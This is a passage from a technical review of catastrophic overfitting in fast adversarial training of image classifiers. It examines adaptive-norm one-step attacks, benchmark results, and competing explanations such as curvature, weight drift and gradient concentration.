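When p = 2, q is also 2 and the exponent is 1, so the formula becomes the l2 step ε · g/‖g‖₂. As p goes to infinity, q goes to 1 and the exponent goes to zero, so every coordinate with a non-zero gradient moves by the full ε, as in FGSM. Intermediate values of p give steps between these two. For example, with p = 3 and ε = 0.1, the gradient (4, −2, 2, 1) gives the change (0.082, −0.058, 0.058, 0.041) and a predicted rise of 0.60, compared with 0.50 for the l2 step and 0.90 for FGSM.

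An lp perturbation of norm at most ε moves no coordinate by more than ε, because a single larger move would push the lp norm above ε. It is therefore always one of the l-infinity perturbations that the network has to withstand.

Mehouachi and Jabari derive the same formula by assuming that the loss is convex, rather than linear, within the permitted region. They support this assumption with plots of the CIFAR-10 loss around training images, which look convex after ten epochs of training. Convexity puts the maximum loss on the region's boundary, and they find that point with a Lagrange multiplier. Their formula uses the gradient at the perturbed image, but a one-step attack has only the gradient at the clean image, so in practice both assumptions lead to the same step.

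### How the rule sets p

The cosine of the angle between the gradient and its lp perturbation is

cos θ_p = Σ|gᵢ|^q / (‖g‖₂ · √Σ|gᵢ|^(2q−2))

At q = 1 this is √(PR1/d), the cosine of the sign angle θ. Mehouachi and Jabari prove that for p of at least 3, the lp perturbation is never further from the gradient than the sign vector is. They want the p that brings it closer by a chosen amount, but the formula is hard to solve for q, so they use a first-order approximation around q = 1:

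cos θ_p ≈ √(PR1/d) · (1 + (q − 1)ΔH)

Raising q slightly above 1 multiplies the numerator by about 1 + (q − 1)Σρᵢ log|gᵢ| and the square root by about 1 + (q − 1)(1/d)Σ log|gᵢ|. The entropy gap ΔH is the difference between Σρᵢ log|gᵢ| and (1/d)Σ log|gᵢ|.

The parameter β is the fraction by which the angle should shrink, from θ to (1 − β)θ. Solving for q gives the rule:

q = 1 + [cos((1 − β)θ) / cos θ − 1] / ΔH, and p = q/(q − 1)

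With β = 0 the attack is FGSM, and a larger β gives a lower p. One training step then runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g at the clean image.
2. Add a small constant to each magnitude |gᵢ|, so that none is zero.
3. Compute PR1, the sign angle θ and the entropy gap.
4. Obtain q from the rule.
5. Move every coordinate by ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1).
6. Update the network's weights on the perturbed image.

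This adds only a few sums over the gradient to the usual FGSM computation. In one comparison, training took 2% longer than with FGSM.

### What the rule gives for known gradients

Gaussian entries have a sign angle of 37.1° and an entropy gap of ln 2, or 0.693. With β = 0.02, the target angle is 36.3° and the ratio of the two cosines is 1.00969. So q is 1 + 0.00969/0.693 = 1.01398, and p is about 73. For Laplace entries, the angle is 45°, the ratio is 1.01558 and the gap is 1, so p is about 65.

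The table adds two more concentrated gradients. In one, half of the Gaussian entries are 50 times smaller than the rest. The other is the earlier gradient with 30 active coordinates. The last column gives the FGSM step that would produce a perturbation of the same l2 length on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Gradient | PR1/d | Entropy gap | p | FGSM step of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.64 | 0.69 | 73 | 7.1/255 |
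| Laplace | 0.50 | 1.00 | 65 | 7.0/255 |
| Gaussian, half of the entries 50 times smaller | 0.33 | 2.57 | 96 | 7.2/255 |
| 30 active coordinates | 0.01 | 25.7 | 88 | 5.7/255 |

Mehouachi and Jabari intend the rule to give concentrated gradients a lower p. It does for Laplace entries, but it gives the last two gradients a higher p than Gaussian noise, even though they are far more concentrated. This happens because very small entries can make the gap in the denominator arbitrarily large. In the last row, p depends mainly on the constant from step 2. The table uses 10⁻¹², the value from their ImageNet experiments. With 10⁻⁸, p would be 57.

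The rule also keeps p much closer to l∞ than the idea behind it suggests. Mehouachi and Jabari observe that an lp perturbation has an l2 length of at most ε · d^(1/2 − 1/p), and they compare this with √dₑ · ε, the length of an FGSM step in dₑ dimensions. Equating the two lengths with dₑ = PR1 would give p = 36 for Gaussian entries and p = 3.5 for the gradient with 30 active coordinates, whereas the rule gives 73 and 88.

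At such high values of p, the attack has almost the same direction as FGSM. For Gaussian gradient entries and p = 73, the angle between the two perturbations is less than one degree, and an entry a hundred times smaller than another still moves its coordinate 94% as far. The lp step barely weakens the small entries that ZeroGrad discards, although Mehouachi and Jabari liken the two methods. The perturbations differ more in length, with the lp one 11% shorter than the FGSM one.

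### Training with a fixed p

Before adapting p, Mehouachi and Jabari trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs at several fixed values, with ε = 8/255. Networks trained with p at 32 or above still collapsed, but later than with FGSM. Those trained with lower values did not collapse, but were less robust to PGD-50 under the l-infinity bound. Their accuracy under l2 attacks hardly depended on p.

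Perturbation length alone could explain much of this pattern, because ε stayed at 8/255 while the norm changed. The table shows the longest perturbation each p allows, expressed as the FGSM step with the same l2 length.

| p | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14/255 | 0.02/255 |
| 8 | 2.9/255 | 1.8/255 |
| 16 | 4.8/255 | 3.8/255 |
| 32 | 6.2/255 | 5.5/255 |
| 64 | 7.1/255 | 6.6/255 |
| infinity | 8/255 | 8/255 |

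At p = 2, the training attack is too short to be expected to protect against changes of 8/255. The loss of length also grows with image size, so the same p gives a weaker attack on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

### Results with an adaptive p

For their main comparison, Mehouachi and Jabari trained for 30 epochs with β = 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and β = 0.1 on CIFAR-100. The other methods are FGSM with a random start, ZeroGrad, N-FGSM (de Jorge and colleagues' method, which uses stronger noise and no clipping) and GradAlign, which penalises differences in gradient direction between neighbouring points. The table shows percentage accuracy under PGD-50 with ten restarts at ε = 8/255.

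| Dataset | Adaptive p | N-FGSM | GradAlign | ZeroGrad | FGSM with random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.31 | 49.51 | 50.12 | 48.32 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32.41 | 26.71 | 26.97 | 23.72 | 0.00 |
| SVHN | 56.72 | 45.64 | 43.88 | 35.96 | 0.00 |

At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, adaptive p scored slightly lower than N-FGSM, at 80.84% against 81.42%. It did better relative to N-FGSM as ε increased, and at 16/255 it scored 37.16%, 12 points higher.

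The results are more modest under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive method scored 42.43% at 8/255, compared with 41.65% for N-FGSM, and its lead at 16/255 was 3.4 points instead of 12. The PGD-50 and AutoAttack tests evidently used different networks, since FGSM with a random start scored 0.00% under PGD-50 but 35.77% under AutoAttack, and the clean accuracy of N-FGSM was 81.64% in one table and 74.73% in the other. The drop from 51.31% to 42.43% therefore doesn't measure how much PGD-50 overstates the robustness of a single network.

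An AutoAttack test is most important for the SVHN result. It is nearly five points higher than the 52.08% Golgooni and colleagues reported for ten-step PGD training, which would be surprising for a one-step method. ZeroGrad's score on SVHN was also more than nine points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-50.

Mehouachi and Jabari trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 15 epochs, starting from weights pretrained to classify unaltered images. They took the figures for the other methods from de Jorge and colleagues. The table shows percentage accuracy under PGD-50.

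| Method | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.21 | 25.86 | 0.08 |
| FGSM with random start | 36.86 | 25.12 | 16.49 |
| N-FGSM | 38.07 | 26.28 | 17.12 |
| Adaptive p | 37.94 | 28.35 | 19.79 |

Adaptive p avoided the collapse at 6/255 and was the best of the four at the two larger bounds. It used a β of 0.1, which would give a p of about 16 and perturbations less than half as long as those of FGSM if ImageNet gradients had Gaussian entries.

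Short runs can miss a late collapse, so Mehouachi and Jabari also trained the WideResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, at 8/255 and 16/255. It did not collapse, but its robust accuracy fell slowly towards the end. This effect, called robust overfitting, also occurs in multi-step training, and they suggest stopping earlier to counter it.

### The FastAT Benchmark

Comparisons between fast methods are often unreliable because every group uses its own network and training schedule. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase and trained them all the same way. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a close variant for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They trained each method with three random seeds, for 100 epochs at ε = 8/255, without additional training data.

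The benchmark's score for each method comes from the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on a small set of held-out images. Under the same protocol, Pan saw plain FGSM training collapse between epochs 19 and 21 with all three seeds. The benchmark's FGSM score of 37.28% therefore comes from a network before the collapse, about a fifth of the way through training.

The benchmark did not include adaptive p, so Mehouachi and Jabari added it by changing only the attack step in the released FGSM training code. They tested five values of β on the held-out CIFAR-10 images, chose 0.04, and kept it for CIFAR-100. The table shows the main methods' accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent.

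| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 | 26.90 | 19.77 |
| weight reset | 50.45 | 27.15 | 20.47 |
| NuAT | 50.10 | 14.41 | 10.20 |
| LIET | 49.99 | 26.64 | 19.88 |
| adaptive p with noise and consistency term | 49.62 | 26.40 | – |
| GradAlign | 47.99 | 25.37 | 17.87 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 | 24.86 | 18.79 |
| adaptive p alone | 46.77 | 24.27 | – |
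| ZeroGrad | 45.94 | 25.00 | 18.15 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09 | 21.42 | 16.33 |
| FGSM | 37.28 | 16.62 | 14.87 |

The best fast methods now match multi-step training in much less time. NuAT, which penalises the differences between clean and adversarial logits across a whole batch, takes about 1.5 times as long as FGSM. LIET, which removes information about the labels from the attack, takes 1.3 times as long, compared with 3.5 times for PGD training. Pan's weight reset is the most robust fast method on all three datasets. Some methods do well on only one dataset. NuAT, for example, ranks near the top on CIFAR-10 but last on the other two.

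Adaptive p alone raised the score on CIFAR-10 by 9.5 points over FGSM and did not collapse with any of the three seeds. Part of that gain comes from being able to use the whole training schedule. N-FGSM and GradAlign trailed adaptive p in the original comparison but now each lead it by about one point on both CIFAR datasets. The two comparisons differ in network, schedule and β, so adaptive p's earlier advantage may have depended on the training recipe.

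The PGD-50 and AutoAttack scores are easier to compare here because both tests used the same networks. Adaptive p scored 51.97% under PGD-50 on CIFAR-10, 5.2 points higher than under AutoAttack. The difference for N-FGSM was 5.3 points, so there is no sign that adaptive p masks gradients more than similar methods do.

On CIFAR-100, however, training with adaptive p collapsed late in the run. The table does not show this because the tested checkpoint came from before the collapse. Mehouachi and Jabari recommend a larger β for CIFAR-100, which would shorten the perturbations further. For Gaussian entries, β = 0.04 corresponds to an FGSM step of about 6.4/255, and the β of 0.1 used in their first CIFAR-100 experiments corresponds to about 4.7/255.

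### Adding noise and a consistency term

The strongest one-step methods in the benchmark start the attack away from the clean image and also penalise differences between the network's outputs at the starting point and at the attacked image. Mehouachi and Jabari added both features. They shift the image x by uniform noise of up to ε per coordinate, clip it to valid pixel values to obtain the starting point x₀, and take the lp step from there. As in N-FGSM, they do not project the result x′ back into the permitted region. The training loss is

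ℓ(f(x′), y) + 10 · (1/C) · ‖f(x′) − f(x₀)‖₂²

where f gives the logits and C is the number of classes. This version scored 49.62% on CIFAR-10 and 26.40% on CIFAR-100, and none of its six runs collapsed. Its accuracy of 56.12% under PGD-50 on CIFAR-10 was higher than that of every method in the benchmark, so a ranking by PGD alone would have placed it first. Training took about 1.4 times as long as with FGSM.

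They also trained the same recipe on CIFAR-10 with an FGSM step in place of the lp step. With one of the three seeds, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 47% to 16% at epoch 37, and the best checkpoint from that run scored 39.21% under AutoAttack. The other two runs were stable and averaged 49.34%, almost the same as with the lp step, though their clean accuracy was about three points lower. So when the FGSM version does not collapse, the lp step adds very little robustness, and its main benefit would be greater stability.

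Three runs are too few to establish that benefit. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%, at 95% confidence. The same calculation for three runs gives 63%, so the lp step and the FGSM step could easily have the same collapse rate.

### Is it the norm or the length?

The FGSM control removed the lp step, so it changed both the length and the direction of the perturbation. Earlier work suggests that shortening the perturbation might be enough to prevent the collapse. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, plain FGSM with a step of about 7/255 instead of 8/255 was as robust on CIFAR-10 as FGSM with a random start. For a Gaussian gradient at β = 0.02, the adaptive attack is nearly the same as an FGSM step of 7.1/255, with a direction that differs by less than one degree.

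Stability depends on more than perturbation length, since N-FGSM remains stable with longer perturbations than FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues credit to the noise. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) tested length directly by stretching the perturbations of FGSM with a random start to the l2 length of plain FGSM perturbations. Training remained stable only when the step before stretching was at most 0.75ε. A smaller step keeps the perturbation closer to its random starting direction and further from the sign of the gradient.

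These exceptions probably don't apply to adaptive p on its own. In both cases, noise turned the perturbation well away from the sign direction, whereas the lp attack without noise stays close to it. So there is little reason to expect an lp perturbation stretched to the length of an FGSM perturbation to be much safer than FGSM.

The best evidence for adapting p comes from comparing the fixed and adaptive runs. Training collapsed at a fixed p of 32, where the perturbation is at most as long as an FGSM step of 6.2/255. It did not collapse in the adaptive runs on CIFAR-10, which used β = 0.01. For Gaussian entries, that β gives a p of about 143 and a perturbation as long as an FGSM step of 7.5/255. If only length mattered, the fixed runs should have been safer.

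There are two other possible explanations. The first is that the training recipe may have helped, since Mehouachi and Jabari used the Adam optimiser in their first experiments but changed to stochastic gradient descent, with weight decay and dropout, for the main comparison. The 200-epoch runs used Adam and also remained stable, which makes the change of optimiser a less likely explanation, but they too included weight decay. The second is that the gradients of real networks may have produced a much lower p than Gaussian entries do. A record of the p values during training would settle this.

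Even if adapting p matters, it may work by shortening the perturbation at the right moment. In the earlier example of an object on a quiet background, the rule with β = 0.02 gives a p of 96 before the collapse. If a few pixels then dominate and the background becomes active, p falls to 36, and the equivalent FGSM step shrinks from 7.2/255 to 6.3/255. Shortening the FGSM step for the same images at the same moment might work just as well.

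Several other methods already adjust the step size, an approach that Teymourian and colleagues list as a separate family of remedies for catastrophic overfitting. One sets the step by reinforcement learning, and another sets it for each image from the similarity between the noise and the gradient. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) adjusts the step according to the gradient norm. It divided the CIFAR-10 training images into groups by average gradient norm and trained a network on each group. As the step grew, the networks trained on the groups with the largest norms collapsed first. PR1 and the entropy gap do not depend on the gradient norm, so the rule for p cannot respond to it directly. But if images with large gradients also tend to have concentrated ones, the two methods may protect the same images.

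Mehouachi and Jabari do not report a control with a shorter FGSM step or one in which p varies independently of the gradient. Both would be easy to run. The first would train on FGSM perturbations, each scaled to the l2 length of the lp perturbation for the same image. If this prevented the collapse just as often, the lp direction would be unnecessary, although concentration could still help set the step length.

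The second control would test that remaining possibility by calculating p for every image in a batch, then shuffling the values among the images before making the attacks. This would preserve the average p and its spread, but an image with a concentrated gradient would no longer get the p calculated for it. Because gradients across the whole batch may concentrate at the same time, a further run would need to shuffle p values between early and late stages of training. CIFAR-100 with β = 0.04 would be a good setting for these tests, since adaptive p is already close to failing there and a difference in collapse rates would be easier to detect.

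## Does concentration cause the collapse or accompany it?

Concentration probably accompanies the collapse and may contribute to it, but no published experiment shows that it is the cause. Other researchers attribute the collapse to a loss that stops being linear near the images, shortcuts that the network learns from the attack, or weights that drift without affecting the training loss. Some of these changes appear before robust accuracy falls, whereas Mehouachi and Jabari report the drop in PR1 only at the onset of the collapse. Networks also collapse under sparse threat models, where a concentrated gradient should suit the attack.

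### Loss of local linearity

FGSM finds the best l-infinity attack if the gradient is the same throughout the permitted region. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at a clean image and the gradient at a random point in that region. During FGSM training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch of the collapse. Accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% under PGD and rose from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM. Before the collapse, the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the FGSM loss.

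Alignment compares gradients at two points, while PR1 describes a single gradient. The gradients (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) are perpendicular, although each has entries of equal magnitude. If the gradient is (1, 0, 0, 0) at both points, alignment is perfect and concentration is maximal.

The collapse also occurs in a network small enough to inspect, with one convolutional layer of four filters. After the collapse, one filter had become an edge detector, and its weights had grown much larger than the other filters' weights. Setting this filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. The filter was inactive on most of each clean image, but slight random noise activated it at nearly half of its positions, which changed the gradient almost completely.

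A filter like this would also concentrate the gradient. In a simplified network with one filter, non-overlapping image patches and output weights of equal size, PR1 is proportional to the number of patches on which the filter is active. If that number fell from 50% of the patches to 2%, PR1 at the clean image would fall 25-fold. If noise then switched the filter on in 50% of the patches, alignment could be no higher than 0.2. The filter would cause both the concentration and the low alignment, and neither would cause the other.

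Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested their explanation with GradAlign, which adds a penalty to the training loss equal to one minus the alignment. The penalty doesn't depend on the gradient's size and doesn't directly favour even or concentrated gradients. On CIFAR-10, GradAlign prevented the collapse at every ε up to 16/255, and also at 24/255 and 32/255 in further runs, though training took about three times as long. This is good evidence that local linearity matters, but the penalty may also have changed PR1, which they did not measure.

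### Curvature along the attack

Teymourian and colleagues use a similar measure, PertAlign, that adds almost no computation. It is the cosine between the gradient at the attack's starting point and the gradient at the attacked image, both of which one-step training already computes. In an FGSM run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign and gradient alignment both began to fall at batch 3,775. Accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD did not visibly diverge until around batch 3,825.

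They also derived how PertAlign depends on curvature. For a small step α along the sign vector s = sign(g),

1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2) · ‖(Hs)⊥‖₂² / ‖g‖₂²

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and (Hs)⊥ is the part of Hs perpendicular to the gradient. Concentration enters through s. If the loss has the same second derivative c in every coordinate and no interactions between coordinates, the formula becomes

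1 − PertAlign ≈ α²c²(d − PR1) / (2‖g‖₂²)

With a perfectly even gradient, PertAlign stays at 1 despite the curvature, because the sign step is parallel to the gradient. The same curvature causes more misalignment when the gradient is more concentrated. However, for Gaussian entries, d − PR1 is already 0.36d and cannot exceed d, so even extreme concentration could multiply the misalignment by only about 2.8. Most of a fall in PertAlign from near 1 to near 0 would have to come from greater curvature or a smaller gradient, but Mehouachi and Jabari saw the gradient's norm rise at the onset.

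The collapsed networks also show a pattern that concentration alone can't explain. Teymourian and colleagues took a network that had collapsed during training at 8/255 and moved test images different distances along the FGSM direction. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high again at 6/255. The loss therefore rises and then falls along this direction, whereas a linear loss would keep rising however concentrated the gradient was.

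Their training method, SORA, shortens the attack when the slope along the sign direction falls during the step. It also draws a separate random step size for each coordinate. They report that SORA consistently avoids the collapse. This supports the view that curvature contributes to the collapse, although the random step sizes may also help prevent it.

### Shortcuts learned from the attack

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants in a network during training, so that a particular input pattern triggers a chosen answer. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a collapsing network learns a similar response to the one-step attack. The perturbation carries a faint pattern typical of the image's true class, and the network learns to recognise that pattern instead of the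 object.

They tested this by adding a penalty when the signs of a perturbation resembled the running average for its class. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, the penalty raised final accuracy under ten-step PGD from 0.00% to 33.99% for FGSM training with a random start. The penalty as written could not change the weights, because the sign function has zero derivative almost everywhere, so the training code presumably uses a smooth substitute.

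Another of their measurements fits the account less well. The sign patterns of different classes were clearly distinct before the collapse, but their distributions overlapped completely afterwards, so the patterns could then carry little information about the class. Zhao and colleagues reply that the class signal makes up only a small part of the perturbation.

Zhao and colleagues also found that collapsed networks contain a few weights far from the average in their layer. Penalising such weights kept all three runs stable, with a final accuracy of 36.21% under ten-step PGD. In the same comparison, GradAlign collapsed in all three runs, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found it stable at the same ε, so its success seems to depend on the training recipe. None of this requires concentrated gradients, because the proposed trigger is a pattern of signs, which doesn't depend on how evenly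 the gradient is spread.

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, propose that the network loses features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. They measure this sharing by comparing how much each last-layer feature contributes to each class on adversarial examples, then adding up the positive similarities between classes. After a collapse on CIFAR-10, the score was 2.1.

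Low scores also occur without a collapse. During multi-step training at 8/255, the score fell from 25.6 to 9.0 while robust accuracy declined only from 47.8% to 42.5%. Networks with ordinary training also scored well below adversarially trained ones, so the score of 2.1 may only reflect the loss of robustness. Wei and colleagues compared three checkpoints of the fast training run, too few to establish what changed first. Their score also concerns features deep inside the network and is not directly linked to how many pixels the gradient covers.

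### Weight drift

Pan tracked the collapse more closely by saving the weights of a ResNet-18 every 100 batches during plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Between two successive checkpoints, accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80% while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%. In a run with a checkpoint every 25 batches, the fall took about 75 batches.

To test whether the training loss reflects this change, Pan took 12 pairs of current and averaged weights, half from before the collapse and half from after it, and tested networks along the straight line between the weights in each pair, with new attacks at every point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every line. On the lines from after the collapse, robustness fell by 69–77%, and the steep drop began 60–80% of the way to the current weights. The collapsed weights did not have a lower training loss than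 the averaged ones.

A flat loss explains why training does not undo the collapse, but not why the weights first move toward it. Pan attributes this movement to random noise in training, but also concludes that plain FGSM training, the method used for these measurements, has a persistent bias in its drift. Curvature, a learned shortcut or concentrated gradients could each cause that bias.

The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under ten-step PGD throughout the collapse. Pan takes this to mean that averaging resists the drift, but the average also moves too slowly to follow such a sudden change. Each batch contributes only 0.05% of the average, so the 100 batches around the collapse make up about 5%. Averaging a random walk only delays its movement. Of the 11 CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed in the FastAT Benchmark, the averaged weights also collapsed in 4, 6 to 24 epochs later, and did not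 collapse before training ended in the other 7.

### The warning before the collapse

Pan also found that robust accuracy fell only after the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack had decayed from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. If both attacks moved every coordinate by the full ε, the cosine would be one minus twice the share of coordinates on which their signs differ, so that share would have grown from about 10% to 34%.

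Pan's cosine differs from the cosine of the sign angle. It compares two attacks, so it depends on how the gradient changes between points. The sign angle compares a gradient with its own signs at one point and depends only on PR1. On a linear loss, FGSM and PGD with enough steps find the same perturbation, so Pan's cosine is 1 for any gradient without zero entries. This holds even for a CIFAR-10 gradient in which 30 coordinates dominate and the rest are tiny, although its sign angle is 84°. A perfectly even gradient has a sign angle of 0°, but Pan's cosine falls to 0 if half the signs reverse during the attack.

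The two could still be related in practice. Tiny gradient entries change sign most easily, so a concentrated gradient could make the attacks diverge sooner. Testing this would require recording PR1 during the same few hundred batches, which Pan did not do.

Pan tried other warning signs, listed in the appendix, but none of them measures the concentration of input gradients. Statistics computed once per epoch, such as the variance of the accuracy curves, gave a warning in only 3 of 11 collapses. A gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy was no more reliable, because gaps of 15 points also occurred in healthy runs. The variance of the attack cosine was more informative. In both runs that Pan monitored closely, it rose 150- to 280-fold over the last 3,000 batches before the collapse.

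The appendix reports a Gini index of 0.79, but this measures how unevenly the change in the weights is distributed across the network. Eight groups of weights, all in the later convolutional layers, accounted for 58% of the squared change. Restoring the most-changed groups to their earlier values raised accuracy under ten-step PGD only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. Unlike in the four-filter network, no small part of this network accounted for the failure.

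About 16% of the initially robust images lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image. These images had smaller gaps between the scores of the correct class and its nearest rival, with a median of 1.02 against 1.62 for the others. Images lost their robustness in a similar order in a separately trained network. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* found that networks trained on images with large gradient norms collapsed first. Those images may be the same ones that lost their robustness early here, because low confidence usually goes with both a small score gap and a large gradient. Neither result requires the gradients of these images to be more concentrated.

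### Resetting the weights

Pan's remedy uses the averaged weights as a backup. After each epoch, the training program measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy is more than eight points below its best value so far, the program replaces the current weights with their average. It waits at least three epochs between resets and allows at most five. Pan chose eight points because accuracy never dipped by more than 6.5 points in healthy runs, while the first bad epoch of every collapse lowered it by at least 9.6.

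The underlying training method is considerably stronger than plain FGSM. It starts the attack from a random point and penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Two of its four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none did when resets were added. Average accuracy under AutoAttack with resets was 50.45%.

This comparison overstates the effect of the resets, which occurred in only one of the four runs. Another run had collapsed without the safeguard but stayed healthy with it, although no reset took place. That run probably stayed healthy by chance, since Pan notes that even adding measurements changes the sequence of random numbers and therefore which runs collapse.

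A more controlled test shows that resetting works. Pan trained two networks that were identical up to epoch 18 and differed only in the threshold. With a threshold of eight points, the program reset the weights in time, and the network reached 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. With ten points, it reset them one epoch later, when the average already contained too much of the collapsed weights, and the network ended at 7.94%. A reset at a fixed epoch, without any warning signal, gave 49.99%.

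Resetting to the averaged weights works only if those weights are still robust. In plain FGSM training they deteriorate too. Resets brought accuracy there to only 38.34%, about what the benchmark's own FGSM training reaches with averaged weights and no resets. A collapse can also go undetected on held-out images. In one run, accuracy on them stayed at 59.2% and the attack cosine at 0.854 until the end, while accuracy on test images under PGD-50 fell to 25.6%. The resets provide little evidence about the role of concentration, because they restore every property of the earlier network at once.

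### Collapse under other norms

Mehouachi and Jabari's hypothesis concerns a conflict between concentrated gradients and the l-infinity bound, so collapses under other bounds are an important test of it. Their stable l2 run used a bound of 32/255, or about 0.13. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, give 0.5 as the common l2 bound, about four times as large. They state that l2 training can collapse too but give no figures. De Jorge and colleagues saw l2 collapses mostly at far larger bounds.

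A collapse at an l2 bound, even an unusually large one, is evidence against the sign angle as a general explanation. The one-step l2 perturbation is parallel to the gradient regardless of the gradient's PR1, so the failure must involve curvature.

Adversarial training appears more prone to collapse under l1 bounds than under l2 or l-infinity bounds, as Jiang, Liu and colleagues found in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2023). The usual l1 attack changes only the coordinates with the largest gradient entries. Jiang and colleagues conclude that networks overfit to these sparse changes and remain vulnerable to denser ones.

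In *Mind the box* (2021), Croce and Hein found that l1 training can collapse even with a multi-step attack. They suspect the standard attack always changes a similar number of pixels, so training covers only some of the perturbations the threat model permits. Their ten-step attack varies that number as it proceeds. A CIFAR-10 network trained with it reached 60.3% robust accuracy at an l1 bound of 12, while an earlier network trained with standard l1 PGD had less than 8%.

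Under an l1 bound, the mismatch is reversed, because the attack is more concentrated than the gradient. With a Gaussian gradient on CIFAR-10, a step that changes only the coordinate where the gradient is largest makes an angle of about 86° with the gradient. A more concentrated gradient would reduce this angle. If a wide angle contributes to the collapse under this bound, the gradient must be too even for the attack rather than too concentrated.

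A broader hypothesis that might cover both cases is that training is safer when the attack direction stays close to the gradient. Adaptive p moves the attack from l-infinity towards l2, and Jiang and colleagues move theirs from l1 towards l2 by stepping along the gradient. Under AutoAttack at an l1 bound of 12, their one-step method reached 50.27% on CIFAR-10, compared with 36.29% for FGSM training with a random start. But they also doubled the bound during training. With the bound left at 12, accuracy was only 38.15%, so most of the improvement over FGSM came with the larger bound.

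Zhong and colleagues report a collapse under an l0 bound, which limits the number of changed pixels. One-step training ended with 0.0% robust accuracy, compared with 36.2% for training with a 20-step attack. They attribute the failure to one-step attacks changing the wrong pixels, and found that neither random starts nor GradAlign helped. They also found the loss much less smooth under l0 attacks than under the other norms. If a few pixels dominate the gradient, the right pixels should be easier to choose, provided that the same ones still dominate after large changes to the image.

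### Timing, intervention and specificity

The table compares when each proposed cause becomes visible and whether an intervention aimed at it has prevented the collapse.

| Proposed cause | Earliest reported sign | Successful intervention |
|---|---|---|
| loss of local linearity | alignment falls about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy diverge | penalty on misaligned gradients |
| curvature | PertAlign falls at the same time as alignment | step size that adapts to curvature |
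| backdoor-like response | no sign reported before the collapse | penalty on sign patterns typical of a class |
| loss of shared features | low score after the collapse | none tested |
| weight drift | attack cosine falls for 200–300 batches beforehand | reset to averaged weights |
| concentrated gradients | PR1 falls at the onset | attack norm that adapts to concentration |

The timing evidence favours a change in how the gradient varies between points, but it does not prove that concentration comes later, because nobody has published PR1 at the same resolution. An early sign also need not be a cause. Pan's cosine measures how badly the one-step attack is failing, which is already part of the collapse. However, Mehouachi and Jabari describe a moderate rise in PR1 just before its fall, which fits poorly with their hypothesis. If that rise overlaps with the decay in Pan's cosine, the attack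 begins to fail while gradients are becoming more even.

None of the interventions changes concentration alone. Adaptive p changes the attack and affects the gradient only indirectly. Mehouachi and Jabari's supplement compares PR1 in training with and without the lp step, but a difference could just as easily result from stability as cause it. GradAlign, the resets and the stronger noise of de Jorge and colleagues all prevent the collapse without targeting concentration, though any of them might affect concentration too.

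An experiment by Andriushchenko and Flammarion tests more directly whether moving every coordinate by the full ε causes the collapse. They trained networks with ten-step PGD but pushed every coordinate of the final perturbation to either +ε or −ε. Like FGSM's perturbations, these change every coordinate by the same amount, regardless of how much it matters. Over five runs, average robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training and 0.00% for FGSM. Moving every coordinate by the full ε is therefore harmless if the signs are right. Concentration could still contribute by making the right signs harder to find in one step.

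Networks trained with PGD also have concentrated gradients but usually don't collapse, so concentration is not specific to the collapse. A sudden increase in concentration might still be more likely to cause it than a gradual one.

The most plausible remaining role for concentration is to amplify the effect of curvature in the loss. Where the loss is already curved, the one-step attack could get more signs wrong if more of the gradient's entries were near zero, in line with the sign counts of Golgooni and colleagues. Concentration could then bring the collapse forward or make it possible at a smaller ε, but it would do no harm on a linear loss.
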